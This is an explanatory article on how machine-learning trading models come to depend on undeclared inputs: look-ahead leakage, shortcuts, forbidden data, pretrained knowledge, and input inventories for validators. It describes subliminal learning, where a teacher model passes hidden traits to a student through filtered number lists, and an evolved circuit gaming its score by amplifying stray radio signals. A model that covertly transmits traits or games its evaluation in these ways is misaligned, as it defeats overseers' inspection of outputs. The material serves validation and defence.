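# Detecting unintended input dependence in machine-learning trading models

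## What counts as an input, and when a dependence is unintended

A learned trading model forecasts how securities will perform, using rules fitted to past data, and its forecasts become orders to buy and sell. Its builders choose its data sources, which might be share prices, company accounts or news. But its decisions can also depend on information nobody chose, such as a price from the day after the simulated trade, a forgotten settings file, or the outcome of a merger that a language model read about in training. Finding such dependences is largely the job of a model validator, a reviewer who works separately from the builders and advises the firm on whether to trust the model with money.

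### From data to order

Software first turns the raw data into features, such as each stock's return over the past 20 days. The model turns each stock's features into a score, which is the model's forecast for that stock. A fixed rule converts the scores into a portfolio, and the orders are the trades that move the fund from its present holdings to that portfolio. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain version of this process as the reference case for studying faulty backtests. In that version, the features use only data available by the close of day t, the portfolio holds the top-scoring tenth of stocks in equal amounts, and the purchases happen at the opening price on day t+1.

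A backtest runs these steps over past data to estimate how the strategy would have performed. The usual summary is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966. *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* (Kidd, 2011) defines it as the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A hypothetical fund that earns 9% a year when safe assets pay 3%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The ratio penalises large gains as heavily as large losses and is poorly suited to lopsided returns. The properly timed backtests that Zhang and colleagues ran on American and Chinese stocks gave ratios between −0.20 and 0.93 after trading costs.

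Alpha is the part of a return that general market and style exposures don't explain (a style is a tilt towards, for example, small or cheap companies). A fund that holds the market and gains 10% when the market gains 10% has no alpha. A trading model is supposed to supply alpha, but an unintended source can produce backtest returns that look convincingly like it.

Take an invented model that ranks 500 large stocks every day. After the close it scores each stock, and the next morning the fund buys the 50 with the highest scores. The builders' documentation lists three inputs:

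- daily opening, high, low and closing prices
- the number of shares traded each day
- news headlines that name the company and appeared before the close

A language model, which an outside company pretrained on a large body of text, gives each headline a score for good or bad news. The builders wrote their list of inputs in good faith, but it omits the language model's weights, the settings file the program loads at start-up, and whatever determined which 500 companies are in the data.

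### Dependence as the effect of a change

The three items on the list are the invented model's declared inputs, meaning the data sources its builders say it uses. Its effective inputs are all the things whose change would alter its decisions, whether declared or not. A declared input may turn out to have no influence, in which case it is not an effective input.

A decision can be written as D = f(Z, W), where Z is the source in question and W is everything else that goes into the decision. D depends on Z if f(z, w) differs from f(z′, w) for some two values z and z′ of Z and at least one state w of W. For example, if a program consults an outside file only on days when the market falls by 5%, its decisions depend on that file, even though editing the file would change nothing on nearly every day.

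Z and D are correlated if they move together in the records, which can happen without dependence, and dependence can exist without correlation. Both happen in the following invented case, a tiny model that trades one stock. The model's inputs are the stock's move yesterday and a setting that determines whether the model follows or reverses that move. A broker keeps a log of the resulting orders, and the model never reads this log.

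| Day | Move yesterday | Setting | Decision | Broker's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | follow | buy | buy |
| 2 | up | reverse | sell | sell |
| 3 | down | follow | sell | sell |
| 4 | down | reverse | buy | buy |

The model buys once and sells once on the two "follow" days and again on the two "reverse" days, so the correlation between setting and decision is zero. Yet switching only the setting on any of the four days flips the trade. The log matches the decisions perfectly, but editing it would not change any trade. A validator who looked only for correlations would suspect the log and clear the setting.

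Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to a backtest. They altered market data dated after the decision and checked whether this affected a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients. The change had no effect on the properly timed version, but it did affect a version whose features averaged data from both sides of the decision date, so future data were an effective input to that version. The faulty averages had no effect on a simple momentum rule, which ranks stocks by their past 20-day return and does not use the averages. A pipeline can therefore contain a suspect source that the model does not depend on.

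When a tester changes a suspect fact and holds "everything else" fixed, "everything else" should mean whatever that fact does not influence. This matters when the suspect information lies inside a permitted column. For example, data vendors commonly restate old share prices when a company later splits its shares, so that the price history has no artificial jump. An unusually low price in an old record may then mark a company that went on to split, often after a strong rise. If a tester removes the later split from the history but leaves the restated price, the trades do not change, because the model receives only the price. If the tester also changes the price to what it would have been without the split, the trades may change.

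A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a variable the model was not given. Some proxies carry this information only because the two variables share a common cause. Changing the missing variable would then leave the proxy unchanged, so the model depends only on the proxy. The builders have to decide whether they meant the model to use the information the proxy carries.

Validators cannot determine from statistics alone whether a dependence is unintended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of models that succeed for the wrong reasons, starts its formal definition from a task and the input features that are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Its main example is a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds and relies on the background. The background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird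 by its characteristics, but if the task is to classify the same photographs by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. A validator therefore needs a statement of what each source is for, as well as a list of sources. For example, "headlines, for news about the company" would allow an objection to a model that had learned to favour one news agency's house style, whereas "headlines" alone would not.

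### Five routes in

An unintended source can reach a trading decision by five routes. The examples below all belong to the invented 500-stock model.

| Route | How the source gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data pipeline | A preparation step uses data from after the decision date or from outside the declared list | A 21-day average price, centred on the decision date, takes in ten later days |
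| Information hidden inside a permitted column | A declared column carries facts the builders did not mean to supply | Restated prices reveal later share splits |
| Stored parameters and settings | The program loads numbers that someone fixed earlier | Sector weights from an abandoned version still raise the score of every energy stock |
| Knowledge in pretrained weights | A component learned facts before the builders obtained it | The language model scores an old takeover headline highly because its training text covered the completed deal |
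| Retrieval at run time | The system fetches material while it works | The builders let the language model search the web, and a query returns an article from three weeks after the simulated date |

Small steps in the pipeline can have enormous effects, though many do not. Zhang and colleagues found that centred averages, which use later data, raised the Sharpe ratio of the ridge regression on American stocks from 0.68 to about 20 for a five-day forecast. Scaling the features with statistics from the whole period also lets later data in, but it added nothing measurable. Choosing which companies to include is a pipeline step too. Elder (2016), in *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future*, describes a backtest in which a market sector looked like a great bet despite its collapse from about March 2000. The backtest left out the companies that had failed because it used only those that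 still existed, which according to Elder are all that most data services carry.

A permitted column can contain hidden information. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, warns that any feature acting as a proxy for the outcome can spoil a result, and that it is difficult to examine each feature when there are many.

Stored settings include basic choices that people rarely think of as data, such as which predictors to use. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out that well-known machine-learning strategies for stocks use predictors that researchers discovered after the fact, so no investor could have selected them at the time. When they instead built strategies from a broad universe of accounting-based signals, performance on later data was considerably weaker, though still positive and statistically significant. By that argument, even an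 accurate list of declared inputs can reflect hindsight.

People can also change a model deliberately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, a developer at the investment firm Two Sigma, secretly altered at least fourteen models so that they effectively replicated the forecasts of other models at the firm. The alleged changes made the firm's trades depart from its intended strategies and cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Checking only the data feeds would be unlikely to catch such changes.

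Builders who use pretrained weights may never have seen the training text that affects their model's results. *DatedGPT* (2026) tests language models on each year's headlines, comparing versions trained only on text from earlier years with later versions of the same models. In one model family, using the later version raised the portfolio's return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) and its Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. Another family, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain, so knowledge of later text does not always improve simulated trading results.

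Retrieval matters most for trading agents, which are systems built on language models that run the whole trading loop themselves. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with market outcomes feeding back into later decisions. When an agent finds its own data, nobody can check a complete list of its inputs in advance. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test for financial agents that work with open sources, therefore inspects the data and the backtest that each agent delivers, and fails any run that uses information from after the permitted date. The same information can also reach an agent by more than one route. If a merger outcome is both in the agent's weights and on a web page it can open, blocking the page does not remove the dependence.

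### Leakage, shortcuts and forbidden sources

Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from data-mining contests. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity to predict) that should not legitimately be available. One of the controversies behind their work concerned a 2010 contest to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the next 60 minutes. KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010) records 609 explanatory variables, 147 submitted solutions and separate winners for the overall ranking and for entries "not using future information". No team reached the top three in both. The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), bases the definition on an explicit statement of the modelling goal, since what counts as legitimate depends on the model's purpose.

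In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields and sorted leakage into eight types. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex models beat older statistical ones failed to reproduce because of leakage, and readers could not have caught any of the errors from the papers alone. A validator who relies only on the builders' documentation may miss leakage for the same reason.

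Definitions of "leakage" and "shortcut" overlap. *REFORMS* calls leakage a spurious relationship between features and target, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts any reliance on a spurious correlation as a shortcut, which would include most leakage. For trading, it helps to distinguish three faults because they appear at different times and need different responses.

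Leakage means that a model is built or tested with information that will be missing when it is in use. In a backtest, for example, the restated prices reveal later share splits. The vendor cannot adjust live prices for splits that have not yet happened, so the advantage disappears as soon as the model trades live. The natural response is to rebuild the backtest from point-in-time data, which preserve each figure as it stood on the day.

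A shortcut relies on information that remains available in live trading but whose relation to returns does not last. Suppose that one news agency wrote mostly about technology companies during years when technology shares rose, and the invented model learned to treat that agency's style as good news. The model still receives the agency's headlines every day in live trading, but its forecasts fail when technology shares stop rising. A backtest on later years reveals the problem only if the relation had already broken during those years.

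A forbidden source is one that the firm may not use, even though it improves the model's results and may continue to do so. Suppose a misconfigured subscription lets the invented model read headlines some minutes before their release. These could be material nonpublic information, meaning unreleased information that would matter to an investor's decision. The headlines are available in live trading, and the link between news and prices is real. Results therefore improve both in the backtest and with real money, so performance gives the validator no reason to investigate. The validator has to trace the source directly or show that the protected data cannot affect the orders at all. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) borrows this second property from computer security to rule out the use of future data.

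## Why learning systems pick up sources nobody chose

Training software searches for the forecasting rule that makes the smallest errors on past examples. A common method chooses the function f that minimises the average of (y − f(x))² over the training data, where y is the return to forecast and x holds every column available for that stock and day. The formula doesn't account for where a column came from, whether the builders meant to include it or whether it will still exist next year, so the model can come to rely on any column that lowers the error. Builders who care where information comes from have to control what goes into x or change the formula.

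### A hidden driver behind two series

An undeclared series can end up with more weight than a declared one even though it has no influence on returns. In an invented example, consumer demand D moves an electronics maker's share price, and nobody can observe D directly. The builders give the model a survey S, which measures D with some error. The database also holds a count of delivery lorries, U, left over from another project, and U happens to measure D more accurately. All averages are zero and all the noise terms are independent:

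- hidden driver: D, with variance 1
- declared series: S = D + noise of variance 1
- undeclared series: U = D + noise of variance 0.25
- return to forecast: Y = D + noise

The best linear forecast has the form aS + bU. Its expected squared error is smallest when the remaining error is uncorrelated with both S and U, which gives two equations:

2a + b = 1

a + 1.25b = 1

The 2 and the 1.25 are the variances of S and U. The other numbers are all 1, because S, U and Y have only D in common and D has variance 1. The solution is a = 1/6 and b = 4/6.

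Weighting each series by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, gives the same answer. S has precision 1, U has precision 4, and prior knowledge of D (average zero, variance 1) has precision 1. These add up to 6, so the weights are 1/6 on the survey, 4/6 on the lorry count and 1/6 on the prior average of zero.

The average squared error in estimating D would be 1/2 with the survey alone, but is 1/6 with both series. These figures leave out the noise in Y, which adds the same amount to every forecast's error. Raising the lorry count by one unit moves the forecast by 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the survey. The lorry count is therefore the larger effective input, although sending out more lorries would not raise the share price.

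Undeclared series can take most of the weight without being more accurate than the survey if there are enough of them. Twenty series, each exactly as noisy as the survey, would together get 20/22 of the weight, and the survey would get 1/22. Pretrained forecasting models raise a similar problem because their training data may include series correlated with the ones a validator later uses as a test.

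### When the relation breaks

Suppose the delivery company redraws its routes, so that U keeps its variance of 1.25 but loses all connection with D. The fitted weights stay the same, and the error rises from 1/6 to 46/36, or about 1.28. Using the survey alone would still have given an error of 0.5, and forecasting zero every day would have given an error of 1.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a shortcut as reliance on a part of the input that adds information about the target during training but none once the model is in use. The lorry count fits that definition.

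Their experiment comes from outside finance, but it isolates the shortcut unusually well. A model predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, given 59 measured features of the problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values changes many of the features but not the algorithms' performance. On ordinary test problems, the model had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the outcome. On stretched versions of the same problems, R² fell to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot affect, scored 0.45 on both. Testing only on ordinary problems would therefore have favored the model with the shortcut.

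### Chance among many candidates

Some series will match past returns without sharing any driver with them. A system might search 10,000 candidate series, all unrelated to a stock's returns, over 250 trading days, or about a year. Measured over n days, each series' correlation with the returns varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.063 for 250 days. The distribution is close to normal, so each series has roughly one chance in 10,000 of landing more than 3.9 standard deviations from zero in either direction, and about one of the 10,000 should land that far out. The largest correlation in absolute value will therefore be around 3.9 × 0.063, or 0.25, and about 15 of the series will exceed 0.2. If many of the candidates move together, there are fewer independent tries and the maximum is somewhat smaller.

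On its own, a correlation of 0.25 would look like a discovery, because a standard significance test would put the probability of such a result arising by chance at less than one in 10,000. If each value were available the day before the return, a strategy that sized its position by the series would show a Sharpe ratio of nearly 4 for that year, before costs. No properly timed backtest in *When Alpha Disappears* had a Sharpe ratio above 0.93. Yet the strategy's expected profit on new data would be zero.

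The largest chance correlation among 10,000 candidate series drops to about 0.08 with ten years of data, but rises to about 0.3 with a million candidates and one year of data. The number of candidates includes everything the builders tried and dropped, which they may not have recorded.

*Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*, a write-up by the entrant who finished 91st in a forecasting contest, describes one safeguard. The entrant added three columns of random noise to the data to spot features that were no more useful than noise. Three columns are too few for a wide search. In the 250-day example, the best of three noise columns would typically reach a correlation of only 0.08, and about 2,000 of the 10,000 worthless candidates would exceed that. A fair comparison needs about as many noise columns as candidates.

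### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Unplanned inputs can also come from outside the data altogether. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set its timing. Layzell used ten transistors on a board whose roughly 1,500 programmable switches, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a computer could set in under a millisecond. A genetic algorithm chose the settings. It kept the better-scoring circuits, combined and randomly altered their settings, and tested the results on the physical board. Each circuit's score was

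a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output and f is its average frequency over 20 samples. The lowest and highest sampled frequencies are f_min and f_max, the target was 25 kHz, and k is a constant. Below 60 Hz, the score depended only on the strength of the output. Layzell had first tried rewarding only genuine oscillation, but transistor networks almost never oscillate by chance, so the search had nothing to improve on. The revised score therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was noise.

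Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits had probably amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond test to earn a good score, and the scoring formula did not take a signal's source into account.

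A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the signal. The printed metal tracks on the board could act as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The experimenters also found that the output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when a person brought a hand close, and fell if that person was in electrical contact with the ground. This confirmed the high impedance but did not show that the signals came from the computers, and Bird and Layzell word that part of their explanation cautiously.

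The evidence for another hidden input was firmer. In earlier experiments, some circuits had come to use the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground. Unplugging it stopped such a circuit, and a simulated version worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. But when the experimenters reloaded the circuit onto the board, it worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed only if they set the switches in a different order, which suggested that it needed a particular starting condition, such as a stored charge. A tester who compared fresh starts with the iron on and off would have found no effect and wrongly ruled out the iron.

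### A contest with shuffled time periods

The trading firm Optiver ran the contest that the 91st-placed entrant describes. Competitors received ten minutes of quotes and trades for a stock and had to predict how much its price would fluctuate over the next ten minutes. The test set covered about 100 stocks and 150,000 such cases. Each period had an ID number shared by all stocks, but the numbers were not in chronological order, so competitors could compare stocks within a period but had no direct way to tell which periods came first. The data gave prices as values close to 1 instead of dollar amounts.

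The winner, identified by the username nyanp in *Top Solutions for Kaggle Quantitative Competitions* (Void, 2022), worked out the time order from the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move. If a share trades in steps of one cent, dividing its prices by a starting price P changes the step to 0.01/P, so anyone who measures the new step can calculate P. One stock's sample rows contain asking prices of 1.00059 and 1.00064. If that gap of 0.00005 is one tick, the share cost about $200. Repeating the calculation for 100 stocks gives each period a set of price levels. Prices usually move little over short spans, so periods with similar sets are probably close together in time.

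The order is useful because turbulent periods tend to cluster. It also gave competitors an advantage that no live trader has, because they received all the test periods in one batch and a period's neighbours could include later ones. Even the 91st-placed entrant, who did not recover the order, pooled data across all periods.

According to Void, the organisers kept updating the final rankings with actual market data, and the leading teams stayed on top. New data in the same format could not expose the winner's use of the time order, because that format made it possible. A person found the hidden information and turned it into features for the software, but the permitted price columns still contained that information after the dates were removed.

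### Facts pieced together from scattered text

A pretrained language model can infer a fact that no document in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on a small dataset of distances between well-known cities and five cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. After about 5,000 examples per coded city, the model named the correct city 56% of the time on average when asked a question that contained no distances. It also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

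A test with coins is closer to how evidence about markets builds up. The researchers trained models on individual coin flips and then asked about the coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers could use the probabilities the models gave to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the coin they had trained on.

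The inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples into the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. The ability was unreliable. Models trained on a mixture of two unnamed functions beat the baseline but scored poorly when asked to identify the functions. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared them, and both are now old models. However, each dataset was narrow and purpose-built, whereas the clues in ordinary pretraining text are scattered among irrelevant documents.

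More recent experiments have found conditions under which models fail to combine facts. *Connecting the Dots* dealt with many observations of one unknown, while *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined questions that chain two known facts, such as who runs the company that bought a given firm. Models that knew both facts answered reliably when the second step followed the pattern of their training data, but failed when it did not. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on an artificial corpus. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, answered almost none of the questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a two-step training example.

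Zhang and Chen then modified the design so that the model feeds the linking entity back into itself as if it were a word of text. Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. With ordinary training on every word, accuracy rose and then fell. These failures involve facts that a model combines internally. A trading agent that writes out its reasoning puts the linking fact into its own text, so the same limits probably offer less protection in that case.

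Deleting every report of a completed takeover from the invented 500-stock model's training text might not remove the outcome, because a later article about the merged company's head office implies it. This problem is separate from a model memorizing prices stated directly in its training text. Training can also affect how much a language model relies on different publishers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from sources whose statements agreed with the rest of the training data.

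### Traits passed through generated data

Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, and the second model can pick up traits that aren't visible in that output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some set-ups, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

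Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer to students, and applying the corresponding shift directly to a model did not produce them either.

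The effect can depend heavily on the details of training. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The preference for cats was strongest with a small add-on and the preference for eagles with a larger one, and both disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The prompt also mattered. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the tester left them out, compared with 9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also cites a finding that transfer mostly stops if training skips the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens (words or parts of words).

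Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must be the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same initial weights, and Blank and colleagues proposed a reason why traits do not pass between different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later found transfer between models that differed in initial weights, training data, size and design. Tang and colleagues trained matching control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait, a preference for a particular animal, and counted how many students favoured that animal more than every control did.

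| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small research models, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and another family, OLMo. Transfer does occur between different models, but it is usually much weaker, and it was often strongest after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

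Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, which contradicts the claim that the effect always needs low-rank adaptation. Much of their detailed work used models with 160 million parameters that were not trained as assistants, whereas Nief and colleagues mainly used assistants with four to seven billion parameters. Both results may hold for the models each group tested.

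Their experiments covered preferences for animals, trees and colours, so whether a financial preference would transfer is an open question. Suppose the builders of the invented model fine-tuned their headline scorer on text from a teacher model that favoured energy companies. If the preference passed to the scorer, searching the training text for mentions of energy companies might not reveal it. A record of which model produced the text would help a validator more, especially if the scorer started as a copy of the same model.

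### Whether an unplanned relation is a fault

Funds pay for alternative data, such as card payments, satellite images and web traffic, hoping to find relations that other investors have missed. A fund that accepted only relations its staff had already thought of would give up much of that opportunity. Some established strategies already forecast one stock from recent moves in others without a full account of why the link exists. Bird and Layzell make a similar argument about circuits, that constraining the search for a design makes the results easier to understand but loses the benefits of unconventional designs, including new kinds of sensor.

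Guarding against shortcuts can also make a model less accurate on ordinary problems. In the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, the model without the shortcut scored 0.45 on ordinary problems, while the model with it scored 0.85. Adding stretched problems to the training data improved predictions on stretched problems but lowered R² on ordinary ones by up to 0.31.

The objection to using an unexplained relation is that nobody can say when it will fail. A model that uses the lorry count has an average squared error of 1/6 while the count's link to demand holds and 1.28 once it breaks. Using the survey alone gives 1/2 in both cases. Adding the lorry count therefore lowers the overall average squared error only if the link is broken less than 30% of the time. Staff who know that the series counts lorries can ask the delivery company about its routes and roughly estimate that risk. If they do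 not know the series is in the model, they cannot estimate the risk or recognise a break.

Defenders of unplanned relations can argue that well-understood relations also fail without warning, and that a long record shows how often a relation has failed. The record is weaker evidence when the relation was chosen as the best of thousands of candidates, because the search favours relations that happened to hold in the past. Researchers disagree about the value of very large return-prediction models, partly because they disagree about how much of the measured accuracy will last.

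The objection is much weaker once someone identifies the source. A fund that learns its model relies on lorry counts can add them to the declared inputs, check that it has the right to use them and watch for changes in the routes. It can still profit from the relation.

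## Listing everything the system can read

A series like the lorry count could stay in a model for years if nobody knew it was there, so a validator begins by listing everything the running system can read. The validator compiles this input inventory from the system itself, then compares it with the builders' declared list. Each entry gives the source's purpose, the version in use, who can change it and the evidence that the system reads it.

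*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) defines exactly when a declaration of inputs is complete. Let D* be the smallest set of data, code, settings and software whose values can change a result, and let D be the set the builders declared. The declaration is complete if D contains all of D*. Nobody knows D* in advance, so the validator lists everything the system can reach, directly or through other systems, and accepts that some entries will have no effect.

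### Lineage, access logs and blocked runs

Lineage records describe how each dataset came from others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes their common vocabulary, a web standard called W3C PROV, in which activities use some entities and generate others. For the invented 500-stock model, a record might show that a calculation used the table of closing prices and generated the table of 20-day returns. Such records cover only the steps that someone has set up to report. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) notes that the software that collects them misses any variable that the program never writes to a log or file or passes to the operating system in a monitored request.

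The operating system or database can log each file a program opens and each query it sends, without changes to the program. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes operating-system logs as hard to interpret and limited to file-level detail. An entry shows that the program opened a file, but the program may not have used the contents. A log can also miss a settings file that the program loaded into memory before logging began. If the model gets its data through another service, the database log may show only that service's name.

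A blocked run replays a past day with access to the declared sources only. If the program stops, it may need something undeclared. If it finishes but produces different orders, an undeclared source probably affected them. Some programs switch to default values when a file is missing, so the validator has to compare the orders as well as watch for crashes. The validator should first run the same day twice without blocking anything, because random numbers or the computer's clock can also change the orders. The test covers only the parts of the program that run during the replay, so replaying a calm day would miss a file that the program reads only when the market falls.

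Lineage shows which data reached a model, but not whether they influenced it. In the earlier example with a consumer survey and a lorry count, a lineage record would list both series in the same way, although the model put four times as much weight on the lorry count. The record would be identical if the fitted weight on the survey were zero. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) similarly distinguishes traceability, which concerns how a pipeline used its data, from explainability, which concerns how to interpret the model's decisions.

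### How often declared lists are incomplete

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that data dependencies can be harder to detect than code dependencies, because compilers trace links between pieces of code and few tools did the same for data. Unneeded inputs accumulate when newer features make an old one redundant, or when a team under deadline adds a group of features after testing them only together. One of the paper's examples is a model that keeps using old product numbers after a company introduces new ones, and stops working when someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers.

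That account was based on experience and included no rates. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured them in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that tracks data and model files alongside code. Each project has a file listing what every stage of its pipeline depends on. DVC reruns a stage only when something on its list changes, so omitting a dependency can leave an outdated result in place.

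In the latest versions of these projects, 54% of the 3,969 stages that ran Python code relied on at least one local code file missing from their lists, and 6% left out the script they run. The researchers then replayed 38,083 saved changes. In 3.3%, DVC's rule would have reused a result after undeclared code or an undeclared setting had changed, and 31% of the projects had at least one such case. The researchers checked 40 of these cases by hand and found a real undeclared dependency in 36, of which 14 plausibly altered the output. Many of the projects are coursework or personal work, so a trading firm's rates could be higher or lower.

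Reused evaluation results were outdated most often, at 4.9%, compared with 2.0% for data preparation. For a trading firm, the equivalent would be a backtest report that describes an earlier version of the model. The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois had this problem in the software it uses to value homes. In January 2024 a one-line correction to its evaluation script replaced a maximum of 1 on estimated values with a minimum of 1. The script was missing from the declared list, so DVC would have kept the old statistics on how evenly the office valued properties. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found outdated reuse in 83 of the 264 changes before the maintainers declared their scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 that followed.

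Software can fill many of these gaps by scanning the code and adding every local file it imports to the list. This cut the share of changes that led to reuse of outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. The method misses imports and file names that a program determines only at run time, as well as data stored outside the project.

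Random reruns are a weaker safeguard. If a validator reruns a share ρ of reused results and compares them with the stored ones, a hidden dependency that alters the output in each of n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With a 10% rerun rate and 20 releases, this probability is 12%. If only 35% of changes to the hidden source alter the output, as in the hand-checked sample, it rises to about (1 − 0.035)²⁰, or 49%.

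Blocking access is hard in practice. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla sampled 40 flagged cases and ran them with the network disabled and the user's home folder unreadable. Only three produced a usable comparison, and the output changed in one of them. That project, which predicts which customers will leave, read an undeclared settings file, params.yaml. A change to the file had added 13 features, which altered the training table.

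Another four cases gave different outputs in two runs of the same version. Most of the rest failed, including five with missing data files, five with missing software packages and 11 with other errors. The researchers had selected cases whose code appeared not to use the network, but two tried to connect. A crash in a blocked run can therefore come from an undeclared source or a broken installation, and someone has to read the error to tell which.

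### Vendor fields and derived features

For raw feeds, a validator can start with the database queries. *LINEAGEX* (2025) presents a software library that links each output column to the columns it came from by reading the queries' text, without running them. This could reveal that a column named "price" holds the vendor's restated prices. If a query requests every column, all of them belong in the inventory, even if later code drops most of them. Because this tracing starts at the firm's own database, it does not show how the vendor corrected or estimated a value before delivery. The inventory therefore also needs the vendor's definition of each field and the date each version arrived.

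Derived features need records of the individual values used to compute them. Meta's lineage system covers graphs with billions of nodes, but *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* notes that it deliberately stops at the level of the dataset. At that level, a 21-day average ending on the decision date has the same record as one centred on it, because both come from the price table. A record of individual values would show that the centred average for 10 March used prices up to 24 March.

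*Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) reports that tracking individual variables in memory adds heavy overhead to both collection and storage. It also stresses the need to follow data between software libraries, which is difficult because lineage formats depend on how each library represents its data. A validator could limit the overhead by recording individual values for a few test dates and keeping dataset-level records for the rest. Proving that a listed source cannot affect a decision requires the separate pipeline checks in the next section.

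### Stored parameters and the Two Sigma case

Settings need a record of changes as well as reads. If someone edits a number in a parameter database, the model sends the same query the next morning and the read log looks normal. To catch the edit, the validator can compute a digest of the parameters when the firm approves the model and compare it with a new one each day. A digest is a short code calculated from the data, and in practice any edit changes it. A match shows that the parameters are still the approved ones, provided that the people who can edit them cannot also replace the stored digest. It does not show that the approved values were sensible. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought, although a mature system can have far more lines of settings than of code.

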